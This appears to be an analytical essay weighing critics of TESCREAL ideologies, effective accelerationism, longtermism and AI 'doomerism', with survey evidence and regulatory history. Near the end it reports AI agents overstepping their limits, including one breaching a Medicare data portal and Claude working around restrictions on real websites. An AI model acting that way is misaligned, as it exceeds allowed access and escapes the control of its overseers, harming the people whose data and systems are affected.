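Effective accelerationism is newer than the seven ideologies, and Torres calls it a variant of the same tradition. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the name as a jab at effective altruism. Guillaume Verdon, one of the movement's founders, posted online as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes revealed his identity in 2023. Andreessen made himself a spokesman for the movement with his manifesto that year. It has since gained followers among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right, according to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026).

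Torres told Marx that accelerationists and doomers are having a "family dispute", sometimes a vicious one, between people with very similar views of the world. They disagree mainly about government. The early Extropians wanted the state to stay out of technology. In the early 2000s some of their successors came to fear that the machines meant to bring utopia could destroy humanity first. Bostrom argued that markets will provide too little protection against extinction, because it benefits everyone, including future generations, and no company can charge for all of that benefit. In Torres's account, longtermists remain libertarian about nearly everything except a few dangerous technologies. Accelerationists trust competition even with those technologies, and say that if many groups build AGI, five good ones can restrain a bad one.

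The two sides also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Many doomers expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to make itself more intelligent, because this would help it achieve almost any goal, and each improvement would make the next one easier. In the fastest version, called "FOOM", AGI becomes superintelligence within weeks or even minutes. Accelerationists think this is implausible and conclude that the danger is tiny. That conclusion follows only if the doomers' argument depends on such speed, and Torres says only some versions of it do.

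The third difference is that longtermists usually want a civilisation to maximise something with moral value, such as happiness, while accelerationists want it to maximise energy use. Accelerationists borrow from the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that living things arise because they are good at turning usable energy into waste heat. A bigger civilisation does this faster and so, they say, obeys "the will of the universe". Torres objects that a fact about how the universe behaves cannot show how people ought to behave. The objection is sound, but Torres understates the disagreement with longtermists by calling it very slight. A galaxy of machines that burned up stars and felt nothing would meet the accelerationists' standard, but would be worthless to a longtermist who cares about happiness.

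Torres asks listeners to imagine a map of ideologies, five feet by four. Effective accelerationism and longtermism would be about an inch apart, because supporters of both want AGI, enhanced humans and a vast civilisation in space. AI ethicists such as Gebru and Bender would be three feet away. Some people in the movements seem to agree that the two ideologies are close. Verdon said that his movement's future contains a pinch of cosmism, and he named his company Extropic. Torres also recalls Rob Bensinger, who works for Yudkowsky's research institute, replying "doomer" when someone on Twitter asked what to call a person who is an accelerationist about everything except AGI and a few other dangerous technologies.

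How close two thinkers are depends on what is being compared. In Brennan's account, Yudkowsky believes that nobody yet knows how to build an AGI that will not kill everyone, and he wants an indefinite pause in AI research. Andreessen believes AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and blames people who delay it for the deaths of patients it could have saved. Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, so Yudkowsky is much closer to Torres on policy than to Andreessen. Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Democrats and Republicans, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The peasant would be right that the parties share these beliefs, but could not use them to predict how either party would vote on a bill.

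Torres thinks the vision shared by accelerationists and doomers still matters because of what both camps leave out. Torres says that accelerationists ignore the harm AI is already doing, and that neither camp says much about Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Torres also fears the doomers, because Yudkowsky would allow military strikes to enforce a ban on dangerous AI even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce an international treaty, and asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without some threat of force.

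### The view from the top of the pyramid

Marx told Torres that the TESCREAL ideas are a "view from the top of the pyramid", held by people who have won the game of capitalism and want beliefs that justify their position. For much of the twentieth century, he said, the American state paid for new technology and industry worked closely with it. Since the 1980s, the technology industry has treated the state as an enemy. In his manifesto, Andreessen defends markets as a way to divert people who might otherwise raise armies. Marx answered in Disconnect that the first generation of silicon transistors went into nuclear missiles.

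Marx also looks at what particular billionaires stand to gain. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who makes money by funding competitors to big companies, argues that those companies use regulation to keep competitors out. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, offers a choice between "stasis and rationing" on Earth and a trillion people living in space. Musk wants to solve climate change by producing far more clean electricity, so that, as Marx put it, people can keep their private jets and cars. In all three visions, the economy can grow without rich people having to give anything up.

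Musk fits Marx's reading better than the claim that the seven ideologies form one tradition. Torres says that Musk probably didn't know the longtermist literature well, and that he already wanted to colonise space and merge humans with AI when he noticed a philosophy according to which these plans were the most moral thing he could be doing. If so, longtermism helped to justify his aims but did not create them. Torres is also unsure how much Musk knows about modern cosmism, although Musk's talk of spreading consciousness to other planets sounds like it. Musk therefore shows that people can arrive at the same vision without inheriting it from the Extropians.

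Andreessen seems a clearer case, since his Twitter profile for a time included "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. But he also called himself a "cyberpunk activist" and an "embracer of variance" there, so he may have been teasing his critics.

### Techno-optimism as a religion

In his essay on Andreessen's manifesto, Marx compares techno-optimism to a religion. He notes how many of the manifesto's sentences begin with "We believe", and argues that Andreessen asks for faith in technology executives because he cannot point to results. Marx draws on the historian David Noble, who wrote in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that technology and faith "are merged, and always have been". Like Marx, Noble thought that hopes of salvation through technology divert attention from more urgent concerns. Marx's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who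 announced the metaverse in 2021 after months of criticism over a whistleblower's revelations about Facebook. The timing was convenient, but Facebook had bought a maker of virtual reality headsets in 2014, so Zuckerberg did not invent the plan to change the subject.

Torres bases the comparison with religion on history. Early transhumanists explicitly offered their ideas as a replacement for Christianity, with a heaven that people would build on Earth. Brennan sees nothing sinister in this, because atheists have long looked for meaning in improving the world. On the podcast, Marx went further and likened Kurzweil to preachers who keep postponing the apocalypse. That is unfair, because Kurzweil has kept to 2045 as the date of the singularity since his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

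Beliefs can also comfort people and still be open to evidence. Marx himself tests some of Andreessen's claims in the essay, noting that the industry promised robots would take huge numbers of jobs in the 2010s, but productivity grew at its slowest rate in decades. This is a stronger argument than the comparison with faith, and people can answer it with evidence. In response to Torres's calls to halt innovation, Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and that 96% do now.

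The manifesto's sources worry Marx more. Andreessen lists Filippo Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who embraced fascism, among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. He also adapts a passage from Marinetti's *Manifesto of Futurism* (1909), replacing poetry with technology as "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Marx attributes the adapted words to Marinetti, but Andreessen's change makes the borrowing look more deliberate. Andreessen also draws on Nick Land, a philosopher who opposes democracy and equality.

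The same list of saints includes the free-market economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, who would have rejected a fascist state. The list is good evidence that Andreessen is comfortable associating himself with the far right, but weaker evidence of what government he wants. It isn't evidence about longtermists' politics. Torres told Marx that effective altruists lean somewhat left in their own surveys, while accelerationists lean well to the right. *Against TESCREALISM* puts the share of effective altruists on the left or centre-left at 72%.

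### The eugenics charge

Gebru and Torres make their most serious accusation in the paper's subtitle, which mentions "eugenics and the promise of utopia". As Jaiswal summarises it, they describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and involved trying to encourage some people to have children and prevent others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to change human traits within one generation. Gebru and Torres say that TESCREAL exemplifies the second wave and has inherited the prejudices of the first. Huxley is one link between the two waves, since he was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

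*Against TESCREALISM* calls this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origins. If having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather does not make someone a eugenicist, then Huxley's eugenics does not make a donor to malaria charities a eugenicist either. This answers the argument from ancestry but not the TESCREAL paper's evidence about living people, which includes their statements, their preoccupation with IQ and their support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence.

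In *Why Silicon Valley is bringing eugenics back*, Marx (2023) made a related argument in April, eight months before Torres explained TESCREAL on Marx's podcast. He starts his history at Stanford University, whose first president was a prominent eugenicist. Lewis Terman developed an IQ test there and used the scores to argue that Black, Mexican and Indigenous people were less intelligent. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor and later a Stanford professor, warned that people with low IQs were having the most children and wanted the government to pay Black people to be sterilised. Marx sees a similarity to Musk's worry that smart people are having too few children, though he notes that Musk does not ask anyone else to have fewer.

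Marx blames a "triad" of effective altruism, longtermism and pronatalism, the movement to raise birth rates, though he grants that not all their adherents are eugenicists. His political explanation is that billionaires who owe their fortunes largely to luck want the public to think they are superior by nature. This might explain Musk's interest in the subject, but it explains less about philosophers who have no such fortunes to justify.

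Among the philosophers, Marx's main example is Bostrom. In Disconnect, Marx reports that Bostrom wrote about less intelligent people having more children, and that in 2014 he estimated that repeated selection of embryos could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Both are relevant, but neither is a proposal to control who has children. Bostrom discusses the first in his 2002 paper on existential risks, but concludes that human evolution is too slow for it to matter. Bostrom's critics have stronger evidence in a racist email that he sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in January 2023.

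Who the charge covers also depends on what "eugenics" means. If it means any attempt to choose or improve children's genes, many transhumanists are eugenicists whatever their history, and so are parents who screen embryos for a fatal disease. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, uses the phrase "free market eugenics" for eugenics driven by consumer demand instead of state coercion. A critic can object that rich parents would buy advantages for their children, or that the practice would teach people to despise disability. These are serious objections to choosing embryos for intelligence, and they would hold even if Huxley had never joined the Eugenics Society. They do not apply to effective altruists who have no interest in changing anyone's genes.

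## Whether these ideologies set the AI industry's agenda

Marx and his guests make three claims about how these beliefs affect the AI industry, and they often move between them within one conversation.

- People build AGI because they believe it will save humanity.
- Longtermism gives billionaires a moral excuse for what they wanted to do anyway.
- Talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from the harm that AI does now.

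Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that belief drives the companies, a critic needs evidence that founders held the belief before they founded anything and acted on it even when they lost money by doing so. Evidence that the belief is an excuse partly undermines that claim, because an excuse doesn't cause the behavior it justifies. To support the distraction claim, a critic needs to show that newspapers or governments are doing less about present harms than they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

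### Belief and the founding of the companies

Torres told Marx on Tech Won't Save Us that cosmism connects directly to today's race for AGI, because Goertzel popularised the term and companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic now pursue the goal. The founders' and funders' ties to these movements are stronger evidence than a shared term. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested.

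People who feared AGI helped fund the companies trying to build it when few ordinary investors took the idea seriously. This is good evidence that their beliefs helped start the industry. Those beliefs explain less about what the companies do now, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested far more and have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

Some prominent people also hold views that profit does not obviously explain. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the winter 2024 cover story of the socialist magazine Jacobin. Sutton thinks that AI might displace humanity and that people "should not resist succession". Lovely also reports that Google co-founder Larry Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist".

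The best test of these ideologies' influence came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to investors. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Torres called them pivotal. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

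Marx told Torres that the dispute showed the split between AI safety advocates and accelerationists. That is too simple, because the board said it removed Altman for not being "consistently candid", and the interim chief executive denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. But the outcome does help to answer the question about belief. People close to effective altruism used their legal power to remove the head of the leading AI company, but staff who stood to make money from their shares, with Microsoft's support, reversed the decision in less than a week.

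### Plans that came before the philosophy

The claim that these ideologies serve as excuses is easier to support in Musk's case. He founded SpaceX in 2002, fifteen years before anyone used the word "longtermism", which fits Torres's view that Musk found a justification for what he already wanted. When MacAskill's book came out, Musk called it "a close match for my philosophy". Marx wrote that longtermism gave Musk's plans for Mars and Bezos's plans for space colonies a "seemingly moral (and scholarly) makeover".

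Torres thinks longtermism gives the rich an excuse and also implies that working on such projects makes them better people. Lifting 1.3 billion people out of poverty would be very good, but it is "a molecule in a drop in the ocean" compared with the value longtermists see in the far future.

This is what a billionaire could conclude from longtermism, but it is harder to say whether the conclusion has changed anything. SpaceX earns its money by launching satellites and carrying astronauts, and its customers don't have to accept longtermism to buy a launch. There is even less evidence about Bezos. His warning about "stasis and rationing" is an argument about economic growth, and in the essay and the interview Marx never quotes him appealing to longtermism. Bankman-Fried's reputation for altruism did help him seem trustworthy, so a moral image can have practical effects. To show the same for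 Mars or AGI, Marx would need to identify investors, employees or officials whom the moral argument persuaded.

### The harms that Gebru wants people to notice

Gebru supplies most of the evidence about present harms. In January 2023 she described on Tech Won't Save Us how AI depends on workers who label data for pennies a task, and on moderators who have to view the material that the systems must not show. She and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini had found that face recognition made more mistakes with some skin tones and genders than with others. She had also read about American courts setting bail with the help of a program that predicted who would reoffend.

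One of her examples shows how exaggeration itself can do damage. After Meta announced a translation system called "No Language Left Behind", a potential investor warned Asmelash Teka Hadgu, whose start-up translates Ethiopian and Eritrean languages, that his business would die. Hadgu examined Meta's data and found that some of it was gibberish, including for widely spoken languages.

Gebru also explained how talk of powerful machines might protect companies. If people think a system has a will of its own, they ask what it will do instead of what its makers have done. A company can then escape blame for a product it chose to build and sell. This can happen even if the public worries about present harms as much as ever.

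Gebru's example from European law fits the distraction argument less well, because a company that wants lighter rules has to argue that its product is fairly safe, which is the opposite of warning that it could end the world. Companies were lobbying for exceptions to the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Gebru objected that OpenAI could advertise something close to a god, tell customers not to use it for anything risky, and leave them liable when it failed. The notes to her January 2024 episode of Tech Won't Save Us link to Billy Perrigo's reporting on OpenAI's efforts to weaken the Act. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does impose duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

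The same episode discussed Israel's use of AI to find more targets in Gaza. That is as serious as any present harm that critics name, and Torres may well be right that people who debate extinction rarely mention it. But this does not show that others would have paid more attention to Gaza if those people had talked less about AGI.

As an example, Marx told Torres that Britain's Conservative government had pushed for the kind of AI regulation that doomers wanted, aimed at the far future. Weeks later, the deputy prime minister announced an AI "hit squad" meant to shrink the public workforce. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how governments assess risks, confirms that concern about existential risk had reached Downing Street and the White House before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. It also notes that the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

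Marx's example shows that a government can worry about extinction while using AI in ways that threaten jobs, but not that the worry led to those uses. A government that wanted a smaller civil service had reason to cut jobs whatever it thought about AGI.

The general argument has the same gap. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers the idea that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from real harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which made more people worry about extinction. It accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

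### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

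Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In later studies, participants also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

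The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is correct, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
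|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 was very close to significant, but it did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

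This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the distraction claim as simply false. The participants read headlines once, while Marx is worried about years of coverage. They could also give every danger a high score, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill cannot spend the same month on another. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

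Other research suggests that warnings of extinction do little to move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that campaigns about extinction had not led to sustained action. People became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, warning of extinction was a poor way for executives to distract voters, if that was their aim, though it might still work on officials.

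### Who fought over regulation

How companies behave towards lawmakers is better evidence about officials than any survey. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A summary on Jacobin's *Garrison Lovely* page attributes the veto to an industry pressure campaign. If talk of extinction were mainly a way to steer lawmakers towards harmless rules, these companies should have welcomed the bill.

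In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then gave large sums to a political group that opposes strict state rules. By September 2026 hostility to effective altruism had reached the federal government. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an article for a London student newspaper, reports that an account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

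Marx has a better case when companies that do warn about catastrophe write their own rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. State laws are one of the main ways Americans can restrict AI now, so a federal law about catastrophes could weaken protection against present harms even if it distracted nobody from them.

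### Marx's doubts and AI in late 2026

Marx has doubted for years that AI will do what its makers promise. In 2022 he wrote that critical experts were not at all sure AGI was inevitable. In the first Gebru interview he compared the excitement over ChatGPT with that of 2015 and 2016, when people expected self-driving cars to replace drivers and software to replace writers. He thought technology more often made jobs worse than eliminated them. According to the notes for Gebru's March 2025 episode, the big promises of AI companies were failing to materialise.

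Later evidence has weakened that premise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software.

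On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

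Neither result proves that AGI is inevitable. People still decide whether to build it, which was Marx's point against MacAskill, and work in software and mathematics is unusually easy to check. But Marx now makes a stronger claim than he did in 2022. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, Marx (2026) wrote that companies warn of futuristic scenarios that "will never come into being in the first place". To defend this, he needs a reason to expect progress to stop, and he can no longer rely on the failed forecasts of 2015.

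He also described the feared scenario as chatbots that "gain sentience and go after their creators", but systems can escape control without being sentient. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by mid-October. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

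*Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), a Tech Won't Save Us episode from 26 November with the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, attributes such problems in its notes to companies' poor management of their systems. This is partly right. Nobody forced OpenAI to connect the agent to the internet or to let three months pass, and Gebru's warning about blaming the machine applies here. But people who fear a catastrophe also expect poor management, and they think it will become more dangerous as the systems improve. None of these agents tried to kill anyone, but they did show that a company can lose control of what its AI does.

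Marx's own evidence of harm in the September article is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police, and the shooter used ChatGPT through a second account to plan the attack. Marx was writing after several weeks of coverage of AI as a threat to humanity, but that coverage had not stopped dozens of victims and relatives, or the province, from suing OpenAI.

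Marx also wrote there that people in the technology industry had spent more than a decade "slowly deluding themselves". On *Democracy Now!* in October, Marx called the warnings "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and a very effective distraction. The warnings can be both, since a mistaken belief can be convenient. But in 2025 Marx accused Altman of inventing the danger to change the subject, and an executive who sincerely fears extinction is not doing that.

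### Corporate power and the reply from the left

Events have supported Marx's concern about the power of technology companies much more than his doubts about the technology. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than that sum in future spending, mostly on data centres and what goes into them. Marx pointed out on *Democracy Now!* that companies which wanted to look like climate leaders in 2019 have abandoned their targets, and that some now build gas plants beside data centres that cannot connect to the grid.

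Many voters share his objections. Political Wire (2026), in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, reported that opponents of data centres won almost all of the 41 local measures held in ten American states on 3 November. Marx (2026), in *Hyperscale is out in two weeks!*, described his book as the first from a major publisher to chronicle both the construction of data centres and the backlash. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders support the local debates but worry, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, that focusing on the buildings obscures the companies' political and financial power. Marx has spent years accusing others of distraction, but he could answer that people can care about both the buildings and the companies' power, just as Hoes and Gilardi's participants could care about two issues at once.

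Lovely shares this distrust of corporations but reaches the opposite conclusion about extinction. He argued in Jacobin that an obedient AGI would be the worker capitalists dream of, since it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union. He said companies therefore have an enormous incentive to build it quickly, and that they have often continued profitable activities they knew were dangerous. He sees the important division as between people who want AI to be more profitable and people who want it to be more humane, and thinks those who fear extinction can be on the humane side. He returned to the subject in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which argues that managing the risks means confronting the industry's concentrated power.

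The argument shows that someone can distrust Altman as much as Marx does and still fear what he is building. It does not prove that AI could cause extinction, which depends on what the machines can do. The notes to *Too Much Computer* (2026), Marx's October episode of Tech Won't Save Us about his book, call the AI boom an "overinflated bubble". If it bursts, towns may be left with gas plants and half-used buildings. But if AI works as well as its makers hope, a handful of companies will own machines that can do most people's jobs, and Marx will have even more reason to want them under public control.
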